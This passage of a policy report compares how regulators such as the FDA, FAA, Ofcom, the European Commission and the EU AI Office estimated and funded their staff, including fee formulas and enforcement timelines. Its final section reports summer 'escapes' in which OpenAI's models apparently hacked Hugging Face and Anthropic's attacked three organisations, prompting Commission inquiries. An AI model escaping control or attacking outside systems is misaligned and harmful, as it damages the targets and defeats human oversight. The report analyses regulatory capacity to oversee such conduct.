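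Eastern Research Group considered the covered work representative of the whole because its share changed little from year to year. A steady share makes the covered hours a reasonable guide to the total as long as the agency keeps working in the same way. But if, for example, a new technology forced the FDA to rewrite its guidance while the number of applications stayed the same, the formula would show no need for more staff.

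The consultancy Booz Allen raised this problem before the formula came into use. In the FDA's *Independent Evaluation of the PDUFA and BsUFA Resource Capacity Planning Adjustment Methodology*, it suggested exploring ways to include safety work on approved drugs and some policy and guidance work. The formula now covers several kinds of work on approved drugs, but still not guidance. Booz Allen also suggested giving managers a range for each forecast instead of a single number, to help them distinguish a real shortage of 10 people from ordinary forecasting error.

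### The FAA's inspector models

The FAA has tried to solve a harder staffing problem than the FDA's. Its inspectors monitor airlines, pilots, repair stations and manufacturers, and much of their work does not begin with an application. They investigate accidents and complaints without knowing how many there will be or how long each will take. They also oversee designees, who are people outside the agency authorised to do some of its checks.

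Congress ordered the National Research Council's study in 2003. The committee examined the Automated Staffing Allocation Model, which the FAA was then using, and found that it left out important sources of work and relied on untested expert estimates. Inspectors complained, for example, that the staffing system put too much weight on the number of aircraft and ignored their age, although older fleets need more checks.

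The National Research Council committee's most important criticism was that the model did not predict what would happen if the FAA had too few inspectors. The committee concluded that without such predictions, nobody could validate the model by checking its results against what happened in reality. No later event can disprove a bare estimate that an office needs 50 inspectors, but managers can use the office's records to check a prediction that with 40 inspectors it will miss a fifth of its planned inspections.

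The committee recommended a new model with measures of performance agreed at the start. It warned against choosing measures merely because they were convenient and numerical. It suggested using statistics for routine tasks with a long record, and simulation for new tasks with little historical data. It roughly estimated that the model would take one to two years and $900,000 to $1.2 million to build, including the initial data, and up to $100,000 a year to keep current.

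The FAA introduced its replacement staffing model in October 2009. By 2013 it had spent at least $9.9 million on the model and expected to pay around $2 million a year to maintain it, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks a Reliable Model for Determining the Number of Flight Standards* (2013). The agency had about 4,000 inspectors at the time. The model estimated that the agency was short of 389 employees in January 2011, 935 in August 2012 and 430 in January 2013.

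Results for individual offices were even less stable. The office that oversaw Delta Air Lines appeared to have 44 people too many in July 2011, 63 too few six months later, and 52 too many in January 2013. The main cause was poor data. Inspectors at 8 of the 28 offices the auditors contacted did not remove airports from a database when an airline suspended its flights there. The recorded number of pilots in command at American Airlines fell by 1,455 in one update because nobody had corrected it for several years. The model's estimates of how long tasks took came from a 2008 survey.

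FAA officials did not trust the results enough to base budget requests on them. The agency asked for 112 extra positions for 2012, when the model showed a shortage of 463, and for none in 2013, when the model showed a shortage of 389. This caution was reasonable, but it meant real shortages could go unnoticed. At one office where the model showed a shortage of 34 inspectors, managers generally agreed they needed more staff, and inspectors said they could not do enough inspections to fully assess their airlines' risks. The FAA had not checked which of the model's shortages were real.

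In July 2012 the FAA added a simulation module meant to show the effects of a staff shortage. It calculated how many hours of work the existing staff could not cover, but not which tasks they would leave undone. To work that out, FAA managers would first have had to rank inspectors' duties by importance, and they had not done so.

By August 2021 the FAA had improved the model but still had no measures of how accurate its estimates were. It used the model only to produce a single national figure, so managers could not use the result to decide which office needed people most. The model counted the time inspectors spent overseeing designees but not the work the designees did, so the FAA could not use it to estimate how many inspectors it would need if it took that work back or delegated more. In its reply to a later list of management challenges, the FAA (2022) said it had fully or partially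 implemented most of the National Research Council's 25 recommendations.

The FAA still uses the workload method. Each year it uses staff time records to calculate the average time each activity takes, then multiplies that average by the number of activities it expects in each of the next ten years. Experts adjust the results for growing areas such as drones and for new automation. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*, which covers 2026 to 2035, gives these figures for inspectors who are not supervisors.

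| Area of work | In post at end of 2025 | Forecast for 2026 | Forecast for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General aviation | 1,616 | 1,665 | 1,640 |
| Air carriers | 980 | 1,021 | 1,010 |
| Large transport aircraft manufacturing | 57 | 53 | 53 |
| Other manufacturing | 194 | 223 | 249 |
| Total | 2,847 | 2,962 | 2,952 |

The total rises by 4% in 2026 and then barely changes. Except where the experts adjusted them, the forecasts assume that inspectors will put the same effort into each activity as they do now. Yet the plan describes new rules for light aircraft and drones that will require expertise in software, automation and data analysis. The FAA can use today's average hours to estimate how many inspectors it needs for its current work, but estimates of the new rules' effect depend mostly on the experts' judgement.

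The FAA says that it examines how its activities would change with more or fewer staff, and that it is trying to test how much its forecasts change under a wider range of assumptions. Both would help answer the National Research Council's criticism if the agency published its predictions and later compared them with the results. Recruitment is a separate constraint, since the agency lost more inspectors than it hired in 2025.

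### How the European Central Bank set its staffing

The ECB had to decide how many bank supervisors it needed before it had supervised any banks. It set up its supervisory arm in only 13 months and recruited about 1,000 people, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Auditors highlights lack of staff for European banking supervisor* (2016). The new body took over direct supervision of about 120 large banking groups.

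The European Court of Auditors found that the European Central Bank (ECB) had not analysed its supervisory staffing needs in the necessary detail, according to EU Reporter. The auditors considered staffing levels "inadequate". They also found that the initial estimates had not fully allowed for workload growth that should have been "easily foreseeable", according to Central Banking's *Auditors’ report notes staffing and governance issues at ECB arm*.

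A new regulator's first estimate may be poor, which is understandable because it has no time records. It can still list the work its founding law requires and estimate a range of hours for each task, then replace the guesses as records come in. The ECB had a harder task because it depended on national authorities for much of its staff. The European Court of Auditors' *Single Supervisory Mechanism* (2016) says this dependence left the ECB with too little control over some important parts of banking supervision. It also says the ECB did not give the auditors enough information to assess fully whether it was managing supervision efficiently.

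The shortage of national staff persisted. In 2023, the auditors reported that nine of 22 national supervisors were not providing enough people for the ECB's joint supervisory teams, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Audit finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk* (2023). The ECB had meanwhile decided not to increase its own headcount from 2023. Such a freeze is a version of the budget method, because it limits the number of supervisors regardless of their workload.

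### Which methods survive when the work changes?

Comparing staff numbers with those of similar bodies is least reliable when the work is new. A regulator can find older bodies with similar powers, but their staffing reflects the tasks and technology of their own industries. Comparisons are still useful as a rough check. A regulator that estimates it needs ten times as many staff as any comparable body should be able to explain why.

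The workload method can still be used after a technology changes the work, but its averages may be out of date. Suppose a new technology permanently raises the time an application takes from 100 hours to 200 at the start of a fiscal year. The FDA runs its formula each April to set the following year's fees. If it averages only the last three completed years, it will assume 100 hours in the year of the change and the year after, then 133, then 167, and 200 in the fifth year. The staffing forecast would be too low for four years, and in a fast-moving sector the work may have changed again by then.

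Managers could correct the forecast sooner, and Eastern Research Group relied on this possibility when it rated the formula's flexibility "Very High". But since managers have only reduced the overall result so far, it is unclear how readily they would raise it. A more dependable solution is to divide the work into finer categories. According to the FDA's *Resource Capacity Planning and Modernized Time Reporting Implementation* (2026), the agency has split applications for generic drugs into complex and non-complex ones in the formula for 2027 fees. If the share of complex applications rises, the forecast can rise immediately. A regulator can also use a shorter averaging period, though one unusual case will then affect the result more.

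Simulation is the best of the four methods for work that has changed, because analysts can add or lengthen a step, or simulate a burst of cases, and run the model again. They can do this without three years of records, but they need to know how the new process works. For an unfamiliar task, the first estimates of how long it takes will be guesses, so analysts should try low and high values to see which guesses affect the result most. The FAA's experience shows the risk of building an elaborate model on neglected databases.

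Small regulators probably don't need an elaborate model. The National Research Council thought the cost of one was hard to justify for the FAA's aircraft manufacturing inspectors, who numbered fewer than 200, and recommended keeping better records of their work instead. Most AI regulators have fewer staff than that, and could use a spreadsheet for routine work and a simple simulation for the few tasks that arrive in bursts.

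The budget method doesn't take workload into account, so it still produces an answer however much the work changes. Every regulator has to do this calculation at some point, and it should publish the result next to its estimate of how many staff it needs, as the FDA does, so that legislators can see how large a gap they are accepting.

A regulator can test its staffing estimate, whatever method it used, only if it records the effects of staff shortages. It could list cancelled inspections, unread reports and late reviews, and compare them across well-staffed and short-staffed teams. However, managers tend to send extra people to the most troubled companies, which can make well-staffed teams look less effective. A regulator that is already adding staff could send them to some teams a few months before others, choosing the order at random where the risks are similar. The difference in unfinished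 work and missed problems would then be a fairer measure of what the extra staff achieved.

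## What happened when regulators built teams for new digital laws?

Three recent laws make it possible to compare how many people technology regulators planned to hire with what happened afterwards. Ofcom enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, which requires social media, search and pornography services to protect users from illegal and harmful content. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission supervises online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and national authorities supervise the smaller ones. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers almost every organisation that handles personal data, and each member state has its own authority to enforce it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads on many of the biggest cases because Google, Meta and TikTok have their European headquarters there.

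| | Ofcom, Online Safety Act | European Commission, DSA | Irish authority, GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff planned beforehand | Almost 350 (2020), then over 450 (2023) | Over 100 (2022) | No number set |
| Staff before or as duties began | 346 (March 2023) | Still recruiting (August 2023) | 85 (end of 2017) |
| Later figure | About 550 (2025/26) | About 130 (early 2025) | About 250 (end of 2024) |
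| Covered | Over 100,000 services | 19 services at first, later about 25 | Most organisations in Ireland, and many technology companies' EU operations |
| Duties began | March 2025 | August 2023 | May 2018 |
| First fine on a technology company | 7 months later | 27 months later | 31 months later |

### Ofcom's estimate grew from 350 to 550

In July 2020, more than three years before the Online Safety Act became law, Ofcom had almost 960 staff in total and estimated that it would need almost 350 full-time-equivalent staff for online safety by 2023–24. By March 2023 it had 346 people working on online safety, according to *Preparedness for online safety regulation* (2023), a review by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog.

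Ofcom had met its plan almost exactly, but the plan was already out of date. In February 2023 it raised its staffing estimate to more than 450 for two reasons. Parliament had widened the bill, for example to cover fraudulent advertising, so Ofcom needed more policy, technology, data and research staff. Ofcom had also decided to create a dedicated supervision unit to deal with the 20 largest and riskiest services and encourage small ones to comply. It had learned from its first year of regulating video-sharing platforms that it needed to invest more in its relationships with companies.

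Ofcom's original estimate seems to have been low partly because Parliament later added duties, whose cost Ofcom could not have calculated, and partly because the estimate left out supervision work. Ofcom could have expected to need people who dealt regularly with the very large companies it was planning to oversee.

The latest official figure is higher again, at about 550 full-time staff in Ofcom's online safety directorate in 2025/26. Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, gave Parliament this figure in December 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2025). In the same month, Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2025) listed 283 people in its Online Safety Group at the end of November. Ofcom said that staff in many other parts of the organisation also work on online safety, so the minister's figure probably includes them.

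An earlier ministerial answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Ofcom* (2025), put the group at 189 full-time-equivalent posts in 2023/24, not counting staff in legal, enforcement and research teams. Ofcom was hiring, so the gap between that figure and the 346 in post in March 2023 does not reflect a cut in staff. None of these counts shows how many are technologists.

Ofcom's duties are still growing. SCL's *Ofcom sets out online safety priorities and roadmap* describes a new law that gives platforms 48 hours to take down intimate images shared without consent. The government has also announced a ban on social media for under-16s and promised Ofcom the money to enforce it. In June 2026 Ofcom received a request for the staffing projections behind that promise. It refused in July, estimating that finding everything the request covered would take well over 18 hours of staff time (Ofcom's *Freedom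 of Information request* (2026)). Ofcom invited a narrower request, but for now outsiders cannot check whether the next estimate has the same gaps as the first.

### The Commission and the data protection authorities

The European Commission planned a much smaller team. In 2022, after legislators agreed that it would supervise the largest platforms itself, it expected to need just over 100 full-time staff. It had about 130 by early 2025 and was aiming for 200 by the end of that year. It had about 25 services to supervise, so it had about five staff for each and would have eight if it met its target. By comparison, the New York Fed's core teams for large companies averaged 12 people each in 2014, not counting risk specialists.

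In April 2023, the Commission set up the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a separate technical group with about 30 staff. Its researchers help the enforcement team examine how platforms recommend and rank content. The Commission also hired data scientists into the enforcement team, so the centre's headcount doesn't include all of the Commission's technical staff.

The GDPR requires each member state to give its data protection authority the people, money and premises it needs, but nobody set a staffing target. Ireland's authority had 85 staff at the end of 2017, five months before the law took effect, 110 a year later and 140 at the end of 2019. It therefore did much of its hiring while its first large investigations were under way.

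Few staff at data protection authorities were technologists. Brave, which makes a privacy-focused web browser, found in 2020 that only five of Europe's 28 national authorities had more than ten technical specialists. Britain's authority, which then enforced the GDPR, was the largest in Europe, but only about 3% of its 680 staff focused on technology and privacy. Brave had a commercial interest in stricter enforcement, and authorities may define a specialist differently. Even so, an authority with fewer than ten would struggle to examine several large advertising systems at once.

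### How long cases took

All three regulators opened their first investigations quickly. Ofcom began investigating an online suicide forum in April 2025, about a month after its powers took effect. The Commission opened its first formal case, against X, less than four months after the largest platforms' duties began. The Irish authority was investigating Facebook within five months.

The time to a first fine varied far more, but team size does not obviously explain the difference. *The Office of Communications Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) reports that Ofcom investigated nearly 100 services in the first year of enforcement and issued 18 fines. More than 80 of those services were pornography sites, and one company often ran many of them. Sixteen of the fines went to six services that had failed to introduce effective age checks.

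Those cases are relatively simple because an official can visit a website and see whether it asks for proof of age. Ofcom fined AVS Group, which runs 18 adult sites, £1 million about five months after opening its investigation. The suicide forum case took 13 months, because Ofcom had to judge whether the provider was doing enough about illegal content and received only limited answers to its questions. Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January 2026, after people used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of real people. The case was still open in July.

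The Commission's cases varied just as widely in length. In April 2024 it opened a case about TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok agreed to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU, and the Commission closed the case after 105 days. The X case took almost two years and ended in a €120 million fine in December 2025. The same enforcement team handled both cases, but only TikTok chose to settle.

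The Commission had done much of its investigation by July 2024, when it sent X its preliminary findings, and 17 of those months came afterwards. In that period X could see the evidence and reply to it, and the Commission's lawyers had to prepare a decision that would survive an appeal. Some members of the European Parliament suspected that the Commission was also delaying to avoid upsetting trade talks with the United States, which the Commission denied. If political caution was the cause, more investigators would have made little difference.

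### Delays that staffing does not explain

The GDPR gives the clearest example of slow procedure. When a case affects people in several countries, the lead authority must send its draft decision to the others, which can object. If they cannot agree, a board of all the authorities settles the dispute. Ireland's authority opened an inquiry into WhatsApp in December 2018 and circulated a draft two years later. Other authorities objected, and the board ruled in July 2021. In September, Ireland's authority announced a fine of €225 million, after proposing no more than €50 million in its draft.

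The authorities therefore spent about nine of the 33 months resolving disagreements among themselves. More Irish investigators might have shortened the first two years, but they could not have shortened the last nine months much. The other authorities' objections did, however, lead to a much larger fine.

France's authority fined Google €50 million in January 2019, eight months after it received the complaints. Google had no lead authority in the EU for this case because its Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions about personal data, so the French authority could act alone. The case shows that an existing authority with sole control could impose a large fine within months, though one case does not prove that cooperation between authorities causes most delays.

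Court challenges also cause delays. In February 2026 Ofcom sent Meta, TikTok and X formal demands for detailed figures on content moderation, including how many users had seen harmful content. The companies challenged the demands on five grounds (Administrative Court Blog, *Information notices under the Online Safety Act*, 2026). The High Court ruled against them on 30 October (The Straits Times, *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety*, 2026).

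That left the status of the demands in doubt for about eight months. Hiring more officials would not have sped up the judgment, but a regulator still needs lawyers to defend such cases, and those lawyers cannot work on investigations at the same time. A staffing estimate based only on the number of companies would leave out this work. Such challenges may be common at first, because companies have most to gain from contesting powers that no court has yet interpreted.

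Ofcom can send more information notices if it hires more staff, but extra staff alone cannot make companies overseas answer them. The National Audit Office warned in 2023 that most of the services Ofcom would regulate had no corporate or economic presence in Britain, and that some might deliberately ignore the law. By late February 2026, Ofcom had sent 197 information notices to businesses with American addresses, according to its *Freedom of Information request* (2026).

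### Backlogs and cases never opened

A staff shortage affects regulators differently depending on whether they can choose their cases. Data protection authorities have to handle every complaint they receive, so a shortage creates a backlog. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that Ireland's authority had sent its counterparts draft decisions in only four of 164 major cross-border cases. The authority disputed how the group counted. In 2024 the EU's fundamental rights agency interviewed data protection authorities across the EU and found that complaints left many with little time to investigate on their own initiative.

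Ofcom does not rule on individual complaints about online content. It decides whether to open a case by considering how serious the harm is, how strategically important the case would be and what resources it would need. That lets it concentrate on the worst problems, which is sensible when the law covers more than 100,000 services and 130 priority offences. But under this approach, a shortage of staff may also lead Ofcom to leave some cases unopened, and these do not appear in its totals of investigations and fines.

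Ofcom could show how its staffing affects its work by publishing how many promising cases it set aside mainly because of the resources they needed. Without that figure, its short queue is not evidence that it has enough people. Exactly how many people Ireland lacked is also unclear from the length of its queue.

EU legislators responded to the GDPR delays by adopting a procedural regulation in 2025. It will normally give authorities 15 months to investigate a cross-border case, with more time for complex ones. The deadline should reduce avoidable waiting, but, as with the FDA's review deadlines, an understaffed authority could meet it by checking less.

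### Did hiring early help?

Ofcom had more time to prepare than the other two regulators. The National Audit Office found that by April 2023 Ofcom had finished 24 research projects and was building five computer systems for the new regime. Little of its early research was wasted when the government dropped plans to regulate legal but harmful content for adults, because Ofcom had concentrated on illegal content and child protection.

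The Act became law in October 2023, but its first duties did not take effect until March 2025. During those 17 months Ofcom had to consult on and write much of the detail, as part of a programme of more than 40 codes, guidance documents and other texts. This work would almost certainly have taken longer if Ofcom had started recruiting only after the Act passed. The early hires suited the task because they were mainly policy staff and people to set up Ofcom's operations. Ofcom planned to train some of the policy staff to become supervisors later.

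Preparing early was expensive. Ofcom's spending on online safety since 2020 comes to about £281 million, including a projected £92 million for 2025/26, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026). About £189 million of that was spent before April 2025, and companies' duties had become enforceable only two weeks before then. Ofcom also told the auditors that some of its recruits might lose interest or leave if Parliament took longer to pass the bill.

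These examples support hiring early when a regulator must write a lot of guidance before it can enforce anything, but they do not show that early hiring speeds up contested investigations. Ofcom's quick fines came mostly from simple age-check cases, and the Commission opened its first case within four months while it was still recruiting. Ireland's late hiring may have slowed its early inquiries, but the disputes with other authorities make it hard to say by how much.

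Ofcom and the Commission both set their initial staffing estimates too low. Ofcom's most recent figure is more than 50% above its 2020 estimate, and the Commission's target for 2025 was almost double what it had expected in 2022. These cases suggest that a new regulator should ask for funding that can grow after the first year. Two cases are too few to show how much a regulator should raise its first estimate, though, and Ofcom's figures may not cover exactly the same staff.

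### Paying from the general budget

Most data protection authorities in the EU depend on their government's budget. For 2020, Ireland's authority asked for €5.9 million in additional funding and received €1.6 million. Budget funding is simple to collect and lets elected politicians weigh a regulator's needs against those of schools and hospitals. But the regulator's workload can grow while its income does not, and a government that benefits from hosting large technology companies has a reason to limit the regulator's funding.

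A new regulator also needs money before the law lets it charge anyone. Britain solved this by letting Ofcom keep some of the fees it collects for radio-frequency licences, which would otherwise have gone to the Treasury. The arrangement lasted longer than planned. In 2021 the government expected companies to start paying in 2024/25, but the first charging year was 2026/27. Ofcom used about £87 million of licence income to pay for online safety in 2025/26.

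### Paying from industry fees

The British fees must cover Ofcom's online safety costs without exceeding them, so that taxpayers pay nothing, according to *Guidance to the regulator about fees relating to the Online Safety Act*. In *Implementation of the Online Safety Act*, a letter to Ofcom, technology secretary Kendall (2025) accepted the regulator's recommendation that companies should pay only if their worldwide revenue connected with the regulated parts of their services is at least £250 million. Companies are exempt if less than £10 million of that revenue comes from British users.

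Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025) explains that every paying company is charged the same percentage:

**fee = company's qualifying revenue × (Ofcom's costs ÷ all paying companies' qualifying revenue).**

As an invented example, if Ofcom's costs were £90 million and the paying companies had a combined £300 billion in qualifying revenue, the fee rate would be 0.03%. A company with £10 billion in qualifying revenue would then pay £3 million. Any money left over at the end of the year reduces the next year's fees. Fines go to the Treasury, so Ofcom cannot pay for more staff by fining more companies.

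Just over 40 providers notified Ofcom that they might have to pay fees in the first year, although the Act covers more than 100,000 services. Collecting from so few companies is efficient, but each has a strong reason to dispute its bill. Ofcom had to send some of them formal information requests because they had not properly explained how they calculated their revenue. Running the fee system is therefore extra work that needs accountants as well as online safety specialists.

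In October 2026, the High Court heard Meta's challenge to Ofcom's use of worldwide revenue. Meta argued that the rules could leave firms like it paying "the vast majority of Ofcom's costs" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta challenges Ofcom's online safety fine maths in UK court*). Ofcom replied that it had struck a careful balance. Britain's data protection authority avoids this argument by spreading its costs across most organisations that handle personal data. Each pays a flat yearly fee, which in 2025 ranged from £52 to £3,763 depending on the organisation's size.

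The DSA fee is based on users instead of revenue. Each year the Commission estimates the cost of supervising the largest platforms and divides it among them, broadly in proportion to their average monthly users in the EU. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous year. If that cap reduces one company's share, the others make up the difference.

If the Commission's costs are €6 million and three platforms have 100 million, 200 million and 300 million users, their initial shares are €1 million, €2 million and €3 million. If the second platform's owner made a profit of €1 billion, the cap limits its fee to €500,000. The other two then divide the missing €1.5 million in proportion to their users, which brings their fees to about €1.4 million and €4.1 million, if their own caps allow it. A company that made a loss pays nothing, however many people use its platform.

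The Commission charged about €45 million for 2023, including about €11 million to Meta. Meta and TikTok sued. Meta objected that profitable companies were paying for the supervision of large platforms that made losses.

On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the two companies' fees for 2023, but on a narrower ground. The Commission had set out its user-counting method in the individual fee decisions. The court ruled the method was an essential part of the calculation, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, which the European Parliament and national governments can block. The judges did not reject the principle of charging platforms. They left the fees in place for up to 12 months after the judgment became final, to give the Commission time to correct the procedure without first repaying the money.

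Ofcom likewise sent its first invoices in October 2026, while Meta's case was before the High Court. Litigation over fees has so far required time and legal work from both regulators, but it has not cut off the income that pays their staff.

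## Who monitors frontier AI now, and how many staff have been called for?

The European Commission's AI Office has the widest legal powers of any public body that monitors frontier AI outside China. Britain and the United States have government institutes that test models, but they can do so only when the developer cooperates or the model is free to download. Laws in California and New York require large developers to report on their safety work, and the state offices that administer those laws mostly receive documents.

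| Body | What it can legally require | Total staff | Technical staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office (EU) | Information, access to models and changes to them, backed by fines | More than 140 (2026) | Most of the 40 or so in its safety unit (2026) | €46.5 million (reported 2025) |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Nothing | Over 150 (December 2024) | Over 100 (2025) | £100 million at the start |
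| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | Nothing | Unclear | Unclear | Up to $10 million (fiscal year 2024) |
| Office of Emergency Services (California) | Incident reports and risk summaries; the Attorney General can seek penalties | No separate AI figure | No separate AI figure | No separate AI figure |
| Department of Financial Services (New York) | Similar reports, from January 2027 | No separate AI figure | No separate AI figure | No separate AI figure |

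Transformer reported the European and British budgets in 2025, citing the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. The British sum was start-up money and may have covered more than one year, so dividing either budget by the current headcount would not show what each body spends per person.

### Institutes and state offices

AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra a week before release show that voluntary access can be early and fairly deep. But a developer can refuse or limit access, and AISI cannot order changes to a model it finds dangerous. Because AISI has no penalties to defend in court, almost all of its staff can work on research and testing.

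The American institute has a similar role but a much smaller known budget. Congress allowed it $10 million for 2024, less than a tenth of what AISI started with. The Commerce Department set it up as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards and has no authority over AI developers. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements and focuses on national security dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It can also test any publicly downloadable model, as it did with several from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025.

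California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The European rules largely exempt testing before release, so California's emergency officials may receive information that the EU's AI Office has to argue for. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

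New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. As signed, it applies from 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That department already supervises banks and insurers, so the new office will have colleagues who know how to question a company. California's emergency office has no comparable experience. Neither office has the AI Office's power to evaluate a model. An office may need a team of AISI's size to judge whether a few companies' reports are true, but not if it only has to read them.

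China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The agency had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025. Its workload grows with the number of products on the market, most of which are far from the frontier. Provincial offices share the work, so even a published headcount for the national agency would leave out many of the staff involved.

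### What the AI Office can require

Christoph describes the AI Office's three main powers over providers of GPAI models as escalating steps. The Office can first demand documents and information. If the answers are not enough, or the Scientific Panel issues an alert, the Office can evaluate the model with its own staff or independent experts and ask for access to the source code. Finally, it can require the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.

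Before an evaluation or an order, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. The Commission settles competition cases similarly, and settling the TikTok Lite case under the DSA saved a lot of time.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Article 101 of the AI Act applies the same ceiling to withholding information or access, although Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for those offences.

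The AI Office enforces only part of the Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes a hybrid system in which only the Commission enforces the rules for GPAI models, while national authorities enforce most of the rules for AI systems, the products that companies build with models. If a software company builds a recruitment tool on another company's model, a national authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model.

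The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, expanded the AI Office's role. The office now also supervises AI systems made by the same company as their underlying model, such as a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model, and any AI system that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission asked for extra staff to carry out these new duties.

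### Reconciling the AI Office's figures

Several different numbers for the AI Office have been in circulation since 2024.

| When | Staff | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | Whole office, with about 30 implementing the AI Act |
| Mid-2025 | More than 100 | Whole office |
| Later in 2025 | More than 125 | Whole office |
| 2026, before August | More than 140 | Whole office, with over 40 in the safety unit |
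| 28 July 2026 | 36 | "Evaluation unit" |
| 31 July 2026 | 38 | Additional staff |

The first row comes from Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament. The figure of more than 140 comes from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, in a reply that Agence Europe reported. Virkkunen added that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. If the unit has just over 40 people, at least 21 are technical specialists. The other units may have some too, but Virkkunen did not say how many.

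The 36 people that Stan reported in July are probably the staff of the same unit, counted differently. According to data.europa.eu, the office has six units, covering regulation and compliance, AI safety, robotics, AI for societal good, innovation and health. None is called an evaluation unit, and the safety unit is the obvious one to evaluate models. The gap of about five people is too small to affect any argument about whether the office has enough staff, and could have come from departures or from a count that left out people on secondment or in support roles.

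On 31 July, the EU was expanding the AI Office with 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies, as McNeil (2026) reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. It is probably wrong to add them to the safety unit and conclude that almost 80 people now oversee frontier models.

The figure of 38 matches an earlier request. In November 2025, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan to hire 53 people to handle centralised enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies try out products under official supervision. A month later, the Commission told national governments that it needed 53 full-time-equivalent staff for its new mandate and could find 15 of them by moving existing staff, leaving 38 to hire, according to *Omnibus VII* (Council of the European Union, 2025), slides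 the Commission prepared for a meeting with diplomats.

These may be the same posts, since the numbers fit, but the Commission has not clearly linked the two figures. If they are the same, the Commission requested the posts mainly to supervise AI products such as chatbots, and the team that evaluates frontier models may not have grown at all. The staff's work will overlap either way, since an official who investigates a chatbot's harmful images will have questions about the model that produced them.

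It is also doubtful that all 38 had started work when enforcement began. Nair reported on the news site Forkast that the office was recruiting about 40 contract agents, who are not permanent officials, including technology specialists, lawyers and operations staff. Applications closed on 8 September 2026. This fits a July announcement of posts that the office had yet to fill, though the report doesn't establish that the two recruitment rounds were the same.

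The AI Office had more than 140 staff before August 2026, of whom about 40 worked on the safety of the most capable models. It was adding about 38 more, probably for wider duties. The total would be around 180 if the office filled every new post and lost nobody, but as of December 2026 no official count confirms that it has reached that size.

### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, and two days later Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported Virkkunen's account of them. The two sets of requests went to different companies.

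One set of requests went to some of the developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they protected their models, in software and physically, against theft by people or by an AI. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitored the use of their models after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies, and said some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months.

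The other set of letters went to more than 30 AI companies and concerned copyright. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train a model, and the Commission wrote to those that had not published the required form or had not answered informal questions. More companies received these letters than received safety questions, but reviewing their replies requires lawyers more than security engineers. The number of letters is therefore a misleading guide to where the office's technical specialists spend their time.

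A company that ignores a request receives a second one, and can be fined if it ignores that too. The office can also move on to an evaluation or an order. Each step takes staff time even when a company cooperates, because someone has to check whether the answers are complete.

The office also has to handle tips and complaints, which it cannot schedule. It launched a tool for whistleblowers inside AI companies, according to McNeil, and a separate tool for complaints about AI systems under its supervision, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. One detailed tip from an engineer could be more useful than a dozen formal replies, but officials have to read all the other messages to find it.

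*EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*, a September 2026 article on the Czech website AI Founders, predicted that with only 36 officials the EU would enforce the Act selectively, mostly in response to complaints. The August requests are some evidence against this, because the office wrote to more than 30 companies in its first month of enforcement, apparently without waiting for complaints. The prediction also treats the 36 as the only AI regulators in the EU, leaving out the national authorities. The prediction may still prove right about investigations, which take far more work than letters.

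### The investigations expected in December

In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests for information about the summer's escapes, in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's attacked three organisations. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. These could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was "currently assessing the replies". As of 6 December, formal proceedings had been reported as planned but not officially decided.

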